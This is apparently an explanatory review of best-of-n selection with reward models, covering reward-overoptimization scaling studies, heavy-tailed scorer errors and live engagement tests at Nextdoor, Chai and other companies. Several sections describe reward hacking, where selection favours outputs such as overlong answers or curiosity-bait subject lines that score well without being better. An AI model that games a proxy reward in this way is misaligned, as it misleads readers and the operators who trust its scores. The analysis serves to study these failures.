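In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models to measure how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and trained proxies on M comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold gain from best-of-n grew roughly in line with √(log M). If the two were exactly proportional, the 500-fold increase in M would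 raise the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

Their theory explains why more data and more candidates have to go together. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and K is the KL divergence from the base model, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further selection can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to support it. The formula can't set n for a particular site, since nobody knows p.

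### Errors with heavy tails

One explanation for a decline is that the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, as with personal wealth. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as true value plus an independent error. They prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true value a lighter one, outputs with extremely high scores are on average no better than ordinary outputs, because a huge score then nearly always comes from a huge error unrelated to the text's true value. With a light-tailed error, such as a normal one, expected true value keeps rising with the score, provided that true value has no upper limit.

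They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates. In all but the most extreme case, the true value had twice the standard deviation of the error, which gives a correlation of 0.89 between score and true value. With normal errors, the true value of the highest-scoring candidate rose throughout. In five of the six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the range. With the most extreme error distribution, selection never helped noticeably. The declines occurred even though the correlation was far higher than Nextdoor's implied 0.50, so good average accuracy does not protect against rare, very large errors.

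*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that normally distributed errors do only weak harm, but that errors following a power law can make the measure negatively correlated with the goal. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) conclude that choosing the highest-scoring output suits light-tailed rewards, but that heavy-tailed rewards call for a more cautious rule.

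Real reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues had a chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. Gao and colleagues still saw a decline with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because the errors depended on the true quality of the text.

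### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of such an error. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model can learn that longer is always better. Selection then favours answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. Each added candidate is another chance to select an answer that scores well because of the error, a failure known as reward hacking.

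Bad texts can also win because their scores vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores in both groups are normal, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

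n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

The same calculation applies to useful and misleading subject lines. Suppose useful lines score 1.5 points higher on average, and the standard deviation of scores is 1 for useful lines and 1.5 for misleading ones. The useful line would score higher in 80% of pairs containing one of each. But n* is about 90, and with many more candidates than that, a misleading line would usually win. The joint normal model doesn't hold here, even though the scores in each group are normal, because it requires the spread of scores to be the same at every level of quality.

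Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They applied six reward models to sets of 10,000 answers, covering 2,878 combinations of a maths or coding problem and a model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as n grew. These problems have checkable answers, so the study is indirect evidence about engagement, where no text is simply correct.

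The damage depends on how the reward model's error relates to quality, as well as on how heavy the error's tail is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which a lighter-tailed error makes the true goal fall faster. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a worst case in which the loss from best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's typical error. For example, the base model might write one bad output with probability 3/n, which means it appears among the n candidates about 95% of the time when n is large. The reward model can overrate this output enormously and still have a small average error, because the output is rare. The larger n is, the rarer and more overrated such an output can be. An operator is unlikely to meet a case this bad, but a low average error doesn't rule it out.

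### How many turning points are possible?

Yano et al. and Khalaf et al. both describe four patterns as n grows: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and steady decline. Khalaf et al. also state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point if average true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. This result does not hold for every scorer.

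Suppose the good texts are those that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. A single draw is good 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of three draws is good 60% of the time. The highest-scoring of 100 is good only 1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 100,000 is almost always good. Real scorers may rarely behave this way, but an operator who has tested n = 4 and n = 16 can't be sure what happens at n = 100.

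The experiments suggest that small values of n are fairly safe when the proxy was trained on the right labels. In the simulations by Kwa and colleagues, most declines began at 100 candidates or more, while operators often use four. But Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's choices, and they point out that this design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Engagement labels can have that mismatch. If misleading subject lines draw more clicks than useful ones, even choosing between two candidates can make the email less useful, however well the scorer predicts clicks.

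### What the base model never writes

The base model also limits how much best-of-n can change the output. A text can win only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. Best-of-four therefore can't make any text more than four times as likely, however highly the scorer rates it.

Suppose 1% of a model's subject lines mention that the water will be off until tonight. The chance that at least one of n candidates mentions this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% for four candidates and 15% for 16. Reaching 95% takes about 300 candidates. If the model never writes such a line, the chance is zero for every n.

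When the best outputs are rare, the KL divergence can level off and then rise again as the number of candidates grows. Beirami and colleagues give an example in which a model has five possible outputs and the best has a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence soon levels off because the system returns the second-best output almost every time. It rises again at around 10,000 candidates, when the best output starts to appear.

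The scorer also has to recognise a good candidate when there is one. Yano and colleagues compared best-of-n using real reward models with a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever the batch contains one. The perfect selector's results improved quickly as n grew, while the reward models' results often improved more slowly, levelled off or got worse. The gap often widened with n, so a larger batch can contain more good answers without the system returning more of them.

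*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a two-part bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a better model. The first part accounts for reward hacking and grows with n. The second accounts for good outputs that the base model seldom writes, and it shrinks as n grows. Even with a perfect scorer, best-of-n needs many candidates if the base model seldom writes anything good.

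### Variety and cost

The gains in the table are in standard deviations, so the gain in clicks depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose the possible subject lines for a post have an average click rate of 3.5%, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Choosing the best of four with a ρ of 0.50 then adds about 0.21 points. If the lines are near-copies with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it adds only 0.05, and even choosing from 16 adds just 0.09. If a model writes the same line 60% of the time, all four candidates will be that line in 13% of batches, so choosing among them adds nothing.

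Operators can widen the spread by raising the temperature or by using several prompts or models, but this can also produce weaker candidates. In the same example, raising the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.5 points adds about 0.05 points to the gain from four candidates. The wider spread is worthwhile only if the average click rate falls by less than that.

Zeng and colleagues compared the two ways of producing candidates at Nextdoor, using only the reward model's scores. With one prompt, the best of two candidates scored 18% higher than a single draw, the best of three 29%, the best of four 36% and the best of five 42%. The normal formula, matched to the 18% figure, predicts 27%, 33% and 37% for three, four and five candidates, so returns diminished slightly more slowly than it predicts.

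With different prompts, the rise was 24% for two candidates but only 17% for three. Adding a candidate can't lower the highest score in a batch, so these figures must come from different sets of prompts or different baselines, which makes them weak evidence about the value of variety. The team also found that its existing prompt had the highest average score of the three it tested, so using the other two meant including candidates that scored lower on average. None of these scores measured clicks, which needed a live test.

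Generating more candidates takes more compute, and each one adds less engagement than the one before. Doubling the number of candidates can raise engagement more than improving the scorer when there are few candidates, but less when there are many. In the normal model, going from four to eight candidates adds about 0.20 standard deviations of engagement, while improving the scorer by raising ρ from 0.50 to 0.60 at four candidates adds only 0.10. At 64 candidates, doubling n adds about 0.13, and the same increase in ρ adds 0.23.

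The amount of computation also depends on how often the system can reuse a winner. Nextdoor stores each post's subject lines, which cuts the work of generating and scoring them to 1/600 of what it would be if the system repeated it for every email. With five candidates per post, the system generates less than one line for every 100 emails, while a chatbot that picks the best of four has to generate four replies to every message.

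## Can prompting do the same job? The Nextdoor email tests

In 2023, Nextdoor tested whether ChatGPT could write better email subject lines than the company's old rule, which used the first few words of a post. The rule kept the neighbour's wording, but it produced an uninformative subject line whenever a post opened with "Hi neighbors".

ChatGPT's lines were more informative but drew fewer clicks. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, ChatGPT's line got 56% of the original's click rate. The team then changed the prompt so that ChatGPT copied the most interesting phrase from the post instead of writing its own. They later added a reward model that chose between the extracted phrase and the post's first words. A/B tests compared all three versions with the old rule by the number of sessions, meaning visits to Nextdoor.

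| How the system produced the subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracted it from the post | −2.8% |
| A reward model chose between ChatGPT's extract and the first words | +1% |

The version with the reward model also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Digiday's *Why Nextdoor is optimistic about AI-fueled growth despite declining user count* put the site's weekly users at 41.6 million in the second quarter of 2023, so a 0.4% rise across the whole site would be about 166,000 people. The site had lost more than four times that many weekly users since the previous quarter.

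Zeng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results. The two losses are easier to believe than the small gains because they are larger and because Nextdoor saw the same pattern in tests of push notifications.

### Why informative text lost clicks

*Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes three rounds of push-notification tests that used prompting alone. Each notification had a short subject and a longer body. The control version showed only the first part of the neighbour's own subject and text. In the first round, GPT-3.5 summarised the post in a subject of three or four words and a body of fewer than 15 words. The next two rounds tried other prompts for the body, first with a summarised subject and then with one extracted from the post.

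| Body of the notification | Open rate with a summarised subject (control = 100%) | Open rate with an extracted subject (control = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person summary | 87.9% | Not tested |
| Phrase extracted from the post | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| First-person summary | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Question | 86.3% | 87.5% |

Every version did worse than the control, with p-values below 0.001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the team removed posts mentioning race, religion and similar topics from the ChatGPT groups only. The groups may therefore have received slightly different posts, which could account for some of the difference.

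In one pair of notifications, the neighbour's version had the subject "My kids got told by someone", and the body began by describing how the children came home "all bummed out". GPT-3.5 changed the subject to "Kids' Halloween Disappointment" and explained that someone had told a neighbour's children they were too old to trick or treat.

The Nextdoor team suggests two reasons why people opened fewer of these. The summary may have told them what they wanted to know, and the switch from "my kids" to "neighbor's kids" may have made the message feel distant. If the first reason is right, the open rate counts some successful notifications as failures, because a person who learns from the summary that a road is closed doesn't need to open the post.

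Some of the text was also wrong or too vague to be useful. For example, a post about a sheriff's office increasing its presence in one area got the subject line "Safe Community Initiative". The team concluded that results improved as the generated text got closer to the original post. Extraction had the best open rate in the second round and was practically tied for best in the third.

Nextdoor also tried a more capable model and a human editor. For invitations to people who hadn't joined, GPT-4 summarised the three most discussed posts in each of 20 neighbourhoods, and a member of the marketing staff rewrote the result. The edited summary replaced one paragraph in a template that the company had refined over several years. After a week, the new version's sign-ups were 82% of the template's. After four weeks they were 99.6%, but both groups had received identical emails after the first week.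 The test covered fewer than 10,000 emails per group and had no reported p-values, so it is weak evidence that the new paragraph reduced sign-ups, and it gives no sign that the paragraph increased them.

### How much of the gain came from rejecting ChatGPT's line?

The deployed email system was best-of-2. It always compared a ChatGPT line with the post's first words, which a person had written, and Nextdoor sent whichever the reward model scored higher. A reward model that scored every ChatGPT line lower would have reproduced the old rule, so its result in the sessions test would have been exactly 0%. Adding the reward model moved the result from −2.8% to +1%, a difference of 3.8 points, but switching ChatGPT off would have achieved 2.8 of those points.

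The reward model usually chose the neighbour's words over ChatGPT's line. In the test data, ChatGPT's line was better for 41% of posts. The reward model chose it for only 37% of those posts, and when it chose ChatGPT's line, it was right 67% of the time. Out of 100 posts, it would therefore choose ChatGPT's line for about 23 and be right for about 15 of those. It would keep the neighbour's words for the other 77, including 26 for which ChatGPT's line was better.

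Sending ChatGPT's line every time would improve 41 subject lines and worsen 59. With the reward model, the system improves 15 and worsens 8. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad replacements. The remaining +1%, if it isn't chance, must come from the minority of posts where the system used ChatGPT's line.

The same reasoning applies to Baidu's headline system, which also kept the original as an option. Chen and colleagues had it drop a generated headline once clicks showed with enough confidence that the original was better. Restoring the original headlines alone would have accounted for over half of the improvement from adding a selector to the fine-tuned generator.

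Best-of-n may not give the same gain without a human-written candidate. If ChatGPT writes every option, a reward model can pick the least bad one, but it can't choose the neighbour's words.

### More candidates and a trained generator

Zeng and colleagues tried to improve the system by sampling more lines from ChatGPT for each post. Reward scores rose by up to 42%, but an online test showed no further gain.

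The reward model may have been bad at ranking ChatGPT's lines against one another, since it was trained on pairs that compared a ChatGPT line with the original. For example, detecting that a post has a weak opening doesn't help it choose among five ChatGPT lines.

Extra candidates also make the fallback less effective. The original line has to score higher than all five ChatGPT lines instead of just one, and the highest of five scores is more likely to be an overestimate. The system would then replace more of the neighbours' lines, including good ones.

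The candidates may also have been too similar. ChatGPT had to copy a phrase from the post, and a short post contains few phrases worth copying. The system also cut every line to ten words, the limit that did best in an A/B test. There may also have been a gain too small for the test to detect, since the whole system had only raised sessions by 1%. An A/B test comparing the highest-scoring ChatGPT line with a random one for the same posts would show whether the reward model could rank them at all.

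The team also fine-tuned the generator, but it mostly learned to copy the start of the post. Of its lines, 84.29% beat or tied with the rule-based line, but 72.11% were identical to it. If the identical lines all count as ties, only about 12% of all the lines were different and at least as good, while about 16% were different and worse. The average reward score rose by just 0.4%. The copying would be unsurprising if the model's training examples were the winners of the earlier tests, because the rule-based line had won most of them.

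According to both research papers, the successful system used a prompted ChatGPT to generate subject lines, and the model that Nextdoor fine-tuned for it was the reward model. Nextdoor's public account, *Unlock the value of generative AI with local data* (2024), is misleading on this point because it says that the company "fine-tuned ChatGPT" to generate subject lines.

### Running the system

Nextdoor deployed the system for nearly 85 million users. Storing each post's subject line saves money and keeps the company within OpenAI's request limits.

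The team also checks the reward model every day, because users' tastes and the posts change. A small share of users still receives either the rule-based line or ChatGPT's line regardless of the score. Their clicks show which line was better, and the team compares this with the reward model's choice. The team retrains the model on the new data if its accuracy falls by 10%.

That threshold is loose. A 10% fall from 66.85% would leave accuracy at about 60%, while the old rule of always keeping the original line would be right about 59% of the time. The reward model could therefore lose nearly all of its advantage before the team retrained it. A better alarm would compare the model with that rule on the same day's data.

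### Does the reward model keep out clickbait?

Zeng and colleagues argue that the reward model guards against clickbait. The tests give this some support, since users rejected several attempts to be catchy. ChatGPT's own subject lines reduced sessions by 6.5%, and notifications phrased as questions did worst in the second and third rounds. A model trained on these users' clicks would learn to avoid styles they ignore.

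The reward model would learn to favour effective clickbait. One of the winning lines was about a boyfriend leaving with the only car. Such a line can be an accurate extract and still get clicks mainly because people are curious about a stranger's troubles. The model's training data records whether people clicked, but not whether they were glad to have read the post.

The prompt also encouraged this kind of line by instructing ChatGPT to create curiosity and, where possible, to cut the phrase off before the end. In the version for push notifications, Nextdoor explained that users won't click if the notification gives all the information. In its example, a post about a son who found a dog barking at other people becomes a line that ends at "barking at ...". Extraction makes invented facts less likely, but an extracted line can still leave out the fact the reader needs.

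Other work on headlines suggests that click data can strongly reward exaggeration. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, fine-tuning a model on A/B test results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Choosing between two subject lines can't change the output nearly as much as fine-tuning can, but it follows the same signal.

A separate check would give better protection against misleading lines. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses one model to steer headlines towards engagement and another to steer them away from clickbait, and an editor can adjust the weight of each. Nextdoor used a single score trained on clicks for both jobs, so it had no way to reject a misleading line that users were likely to click.

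### Would a newer model change the result?

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes in 2023, such as inventing details or ignoring a word limit, came from limited ability, and newer models make fewer of them. Other causes of the result don't depend on ability. Even a perfect summary can remove the reason to click, and a general-purpose model still hasn't been trained on a particular site's click records.

Newer models are better at predicting clicks. In November 2026, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 picked the more-clicked of two Upworthy headlines 72.1% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 42.5% on Nextdoor's subject lines, although the two tests used different pairs. The Upworthy test used the pair with the clearest difference in clicks from each experiment, which makes it easier than choosing between typical candidates.

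Training on clicks still helped much more. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 53.7% of the time when prompted and 86.5% after training on results from the same site. Even a simple classifier built on sentence embeddings, which represent each headline as a list of numbers, reached about 75%. But training only matched prompting on a set of news clicks where the prompted model could also see the reader's history.

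These figures measure how well a model picks text that gets clicks, but a model that does this poorly could still write such text well. Live tests from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on writing, and their results for prompting alone are mixed.

*Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the Japanese marketplace Mercari in which GPT-4o mini wrote email titles for people who had stopped using the app. Over a million users took part. The control title named one recommended item, followed by a fixed phrase saying that it and other items were on sale. The new titles raised taps on items inside the email by a statistically significant 24%, but the 0.46% rise in the open rate was not significant. The team thinks the titles gave people a clearer idea of what was inside. If so, an operator who looked only at opens would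 have missed most of the effect. The share of targeted users who bought something did not rise.

Prompting may have done better here than at Nextdoor because it was compared with a stock phrase, which is easier to beat than a neighbour's own words. The system also sent 0.9% fewer emails to the group with the new titles, a difference that random assignment doesn't explain. This difference is far too small to explain the extra taps, but it could matter for the small change in opens.

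The Chinese video app Kuaishou compared a prompted model with a system that combined training and selection. Its existing push notifications came from DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model prompted with retrieved material. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write candidates in several styles, such as suspenseful or practical. A small reward model trained on A/B tests then compared them with the existing notification and picked the best. The new system replaced 85.2% of DeepSeek-V3's notifications by send volume and raised their click rate by 14.08%. Daily active users rose by 0.067%.

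This is the strongest live result against relying on prompting alone, but the test changed the model that wrote the notifications and added the selector at the same time. An offline comparison suggests that both changes mattered. Before the smaller model was fine-tuned, the reward model ranked one of its candidates above the existing notification for 44% of videos. After fine-tuning, the figure was 83%. These percentages come from the reward model's rankings, so they don't show how many of the replacements users would have preferred.

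Meta has reported the best results for AI-written lines against human ones. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) sent a promotional email to 5.1 million people using 50 texts, 10 written by people and 40 by a language model. The model started from human-written text, wrote five variants, received their ranking from a scorer trained on clicks, and wrote five more. The best AI text had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one. In two smaller tests, the advantages were 46.7% and 36.2%.

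The AI texts took the top six places, but there were four times as many of them as human texts. If the two groups had been equally good, AI texts would have taken all six places about 24% of the time. At least half of the AI texts did no better than the average human one. The experiment therefore shows that a large batch of AI texts can contain excellent ones, but it doesn't show that a typical AI text is better than a human one. It also can't show how much the scorer's guidance helped, because it had no group of texts written by prompting alone.

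The scorer ranked the final batch poorly. The text it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, the winner was 19th in its ranking, and none of its top ten AI texts beat the best human one. Meta found the winner by sending every text to some recipients, then shifting later emails towards the texts that people were opening. In a simulation based on the results, finding a text better than the best human one took about 10,000 emails. Nextdoor's average post goes out in about 600 emails, so a test of 50 subject lines would send each one to about 12 people.

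## Does selection keep people talking? The Chai chatbot tests

Nextdoor could measure whether a subject line brought people to its site, while a chatbot company can follow the same users through many conversations and check whether they are still using the app a month later. Chai Research did this on its companion app, where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Selection made conversations longer and kept more users for thirty days, but the scorer with the largest effect on conversation length gave the smallest improvement in retention.

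Irvine and colleagues started from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had produced bland replies. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies, and a reward model built on GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, selected one. The smallest version of the reward model had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot.

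The team ran two kinds of A/B test. In the shorter test, they randomly assigned new and existing users to the chatbot with or without the scorer and measured mean conversation length over the next twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. If a scorer beat the best earlier one, they ran a longer test that tracked at least 10,000 new users per group for thirty days. Each user kept the same underlying chatbot throughout but could switch between characters.

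### Three scorers, compared for a month

The most informative experiment compared three scorers with a control group that used no scorer. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of replies regenerated | Change in day-30 retention |
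|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes. If 10% of the control group had still been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would mean that about 13% of the best group was still active. Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual rates.

The paper also doesn't define its margins of error. If they are standard errors, all three scorers clearly improved retention. The gap between the first two scorers is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The combined scorer's lead over the "doesn't regenerate" scorer could easily be due to chance.

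The "user continues" scorer produced the longest conversations and the largest fall in regenerated replies, but it raised retention the least. A company that relied on either of the first two measures would therefore have chosen the wrong scorer. Chai normally ran the thirty-day test only on scorers that set a new record for conversation length. That rule would have excluded the "doesn't regenerate" scorer, which raised retention about twice as much as the "user continues" scorer.

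One possible reason is that a user who regenerates a reply has rejected that particular reply, while a user who leaves may just have to go to work. Regenerating was also more common than leaving. In a blog post about the same project, Chai estimated that users regenerated about 20% of replies, while only about 9% of replies were the last in their conversation.

Another possibility is that the "user continues" scorer favoured replies that prompt an answer, such as questions or unfinished scenes, without making the chatbot more enjoyable. Irvine and colleagues didn't compare the wording of the replies each scorer chose, so this is a guess.

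The team averaged conversation length over conversations, not users, which could also explain part of the difference. Suppose one chatbot keeps 60 regular users, who have one 40-message conversation each. A better chatbot keeps those users and also 40 casual users, who have one ten-message conversation each. Retention is higher, but the average conversation falls from 40 messages to 28. A scorer that keeps casual users can therefore look worse on length than it would if the same people were in both groups.

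The retention gains grew during the month, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of days. Irvine and colleagues took this to mean that the share of remaining users decays exponentially, and that selection slows the decay. But a straight line against the logarithm of time fits a power law better:

R(k) = R(1) · k^β

Here R(k) is the share of users active on day k, and β is negative. If selection changes β slightly, the ratio between the two groups' retention rates grows with log k. Under exponential decay, this ratio would grow much faster in later weeks. Chai's next paper used the power law, under which the retention advantage keeps growing after day 30, but more and more slowly.

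### More candidates or a faster reply?

Compared with selecting from four replies, selecting from eight lengthened conversations by 6.9% (± 1.3), and selecting from 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. The second doubling helped about as much as the first. The normal model of selection predicts a slightly smaller gain from the second doubling, for a total of about 12.9% with 16 replies, but the difference is small enough to be noise. The team tested these larger batches only on conversation length, so whether they also improve retention is unknown.

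An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6.1%. At that rate, about 2.3 seconds of extra waiting would cancel the gain from increasing the number of candidates from four to eight.

The trade-off may have been more favourable in practice than this suggests. Users in the eight-candidate group presumably experienced any delay the extra candidates caused, so the 6.9% gain already reflects that delay unless the team equalised response times. In that case, the computing bill, which doubles when the number of candidates doubles, is a stronger reason than delay to keep n small. The team kept n at four as a compromise between quality, cost and speed. According to Chai's blog post, it could not test 32 candidates because replies would have been too slow.

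### More data or a larger scorer?

Unlike generating more candidates, training the scorer on more data improved the chatbot without adding computation to each reply. Irvine and colleagues trained GPT-2 scorers on between 62,000 and 24 million rows, each containing one reply and the conversation before it. Every tenfold increase in rows added about 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length over the control, so doubling the data added about 3.4 points. With 24 million rows, the gain was about 50%.

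About 14 of those points came from a different change. Partway through the series, the team began showing the scorer the last 256 tokens of the conversation instead of only the last three exchanges. Doubling this to 512 tokens made no measurable difference.

Making the scorer larger helped less than giving it more data. In a test with 12 million rows, the smallest GPT-2 scorer raised conversation length by 28.0%. A version with 774 million parameters raised it by 33.0%, and one with 1.5 billion raised it by 32.8%. Across the four sizes tested, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 5 points, less than half the benefit of a tenfold increase in data. Data was also easy for Chai to get because, according to the blog post, the app served more than 70 million replies a day, which produced 24 million new rows in about eight hours.

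The type of model also mattered. With roughly 100,000 training rows each, scorers built on RoBERTa, a model designed for analysing text, raised conversation length by 0.8% to 3.3%, while a small GPT-2 scorer raised it by 8.8%. One RoBERTa scorer was nearly three times as large as the GPT-2 scorer, so size doesn't explain the difference.

Star ratings were less useful than behaviour. A scorer that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars out of four raised conversation length by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three stars raised it by 9.8%. One that predicted four stars raised it by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. This is plausible, because most rated replies get four stars. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the evidence for the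 difference is moderate.

### Does the scorer work on a different chatbot?

A scorer might only correct tendencies specific to the chatbot it was developed with. To check, the team also ran a four-group test of a small GPT-2 scorer on Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned.

| Chatbot | Without the scorer | With the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's version of GPT-J | Control | +36.9% |
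| Pygmalion | +16.4% | +54.3% |

The two separate improvements, 16.4% and 36.9%, add up to 53.3%, close to the 54.3% that the team measured for both together. Selection therefore didn't just make up for a weak base model. Adding the scorer to Pygmalion lengthened conversations by about 33%, slightly less than adding it to Chai's own model did.

This result is encouraging for an operator who plans to replace the chatbot and keep the scorer. The test of transfer was fairly easy, though, because both chatbots came from the same 6-billion-parameter model and served users of the same app.

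### How reliable are the results?

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment on a live product. The differences in conversation length are many times larger than the reported margins, so selection very likely had an effect on length. The exact sizes of the differences are much less certain.

Comparisons across tests, such as the one between more data and a larger scorer, are less precise than they look. With the same Chai chatbot, the small GPT-2 scorer raised conversation length by 28.0% in the test of scorer sizes and by 36.9% in the Pygmalion test. The difference is nearly three times the gap expected from the stated margins, which cover chance within one test but not changes in the app and its users between tests.

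Gains were also larger in the short tests than in the month-long one. A "user continues" scorer trained on 12 million rows raised conversation length by 50.9% in a twelve-hour test and 23.6% over thirty days. For scorers that predicted regeneration, the gains were 20.6% and 3.6%. The month-long test included only new users, and some settings may have differed between the tests. The effect may also fade as people get used to the chatbot.

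The abstract overstates the paper's results. It reports an increase in conversation length of "up to 70%", which "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%. The largest increase in length reported in the body is 54.3%, and that includes the benefit of switching to Pygmalion. The 70% figure may come from using 16 candidates, since a 50.9% gain followed by a further 13.6% would make about 71%. Even so, the scorer that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8% in the same test. The retention figure has better support, although a standard error of 4.5 points would put the plausible range at roughly 21% to 39%.

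The posted paper is unfinished. The letter X stands in for several missing numbers, including the size of the gain from labelling the last two replies as bad and the margin of error for 16 candidates. One paragraph still contains a note to add a hypothesis and a conclusion. Chai released its models and a large anonymised set of conversations, so outsiders can train their own scorers. But only Chai can repeat the live tests, and it had a commercial interest in the result.

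The team measured average length using only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones could dominate the average. On 25 October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The cutoff means that if a more engaging chatbot extends a conversation from 95 messages to 105, the average no longer includes it, and the measured length can fall. The app also limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day. The results therefore describe typical conversations and give almost no information about people who talk to the chatbot for hours.

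Irvine and colleagues did not measure users' wellbeing. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back more often, which is reasonable for an entertainment product. But some people who stay longer may not be glad they did, and the study has no data that could separate enjoyment from habit or dependence.

### From conversation length to time spent

Chai changed its measure of engagement in its next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It counted a user as engaged at a given moment if they interacted with the chatbot shortly before or after it, then divided the number of engaged users by the size of the original group. If 1,000 people joined on the same day and 30 of them are chatting around eight o'clock on a later evening, engagement at that moment is 3%.

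The new measure avoids two problems with conversation length. It counts very long conversations, and it counts people who have left the app as zero, so losing casual users can't raise a chatbot's score. (The paper calls the measure average time per visiting user, but its formula divides by everyone in the original group.) The measure also rewards time spent more directly, since someone who chats for four hours contributes four times as much as someone who chats for one, whether or not they meant to stay that long.

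Lu and colleagues tested blending, in which several chatbots take turns within one conversation. For each reply, the system picks one of three models at random: Chai's own 6-billion-parameter model, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, or Pygmalion. Each model receives the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, so the models influence one another.

Unlike best-of-n, the blending system picks one of the three models before generating a reply, and no scorer compares the three. But each model used best-of-n with a reward model to choose its own replies, so the experiment measures what blending adds to best-of-n.

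The blend had higher engagement and retention than any of its three components or OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On their own, the three small models had lower engagement than GPT-3.5, even with fine-tuning and a reward model, so the blend's advantage seems to have come from mixing them. By the paper's estimate, the blend needed 1.4 times as much computation as Pygmalion, while GPT-3.5 needed 29 times as much.

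Lu and colleagues suggest that the models' different strengths make conversations more varied. That would fit with the limits of best-of-n, which can only choose among the replies one model tends to write. They did not test this explanation. A natural comparison would be to have all three models answer every message and use the reward model to pick a reply, which would take three times the computation. For future work, Lu and colleagues propose a classifier that predicts which model will write the most engaging next reply, so that only that model has to run.

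The paper's text describes groups of at least 10,000 users and results for day 20, but a figure caption gives 5,000 users per model and day 30. Even day-30 retention may be a misleading proxy for long-term retention. Vicuna kept fewer users than the blend at first but lost them more slowly, and Lu and colleagues estimate that it would catch up after about a year.

### What Chai has done since

Chai later raised the number of candidates from four to eight, accepting the doubled cost that had previously led it to stay at four. A timeline on its website dates best-of-4 to March 2023 and best-of-8 to December 2023.

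Since then, Chai has published claims about its methods but little that outsiders can check. Its *Applied Research* page still includes rejection sampling among its techniques and lists only two papers, the ones from 2023 and 2024. In a June 2025 press release, Chai credited best-of-n and two training methods with more engaging conversations and better day-30 retention. Chai also compared the time people spend in its app with the time they spend in ChatGPT's, but people choose the two apps for different purposes, so the comparison can't show whether selection works.

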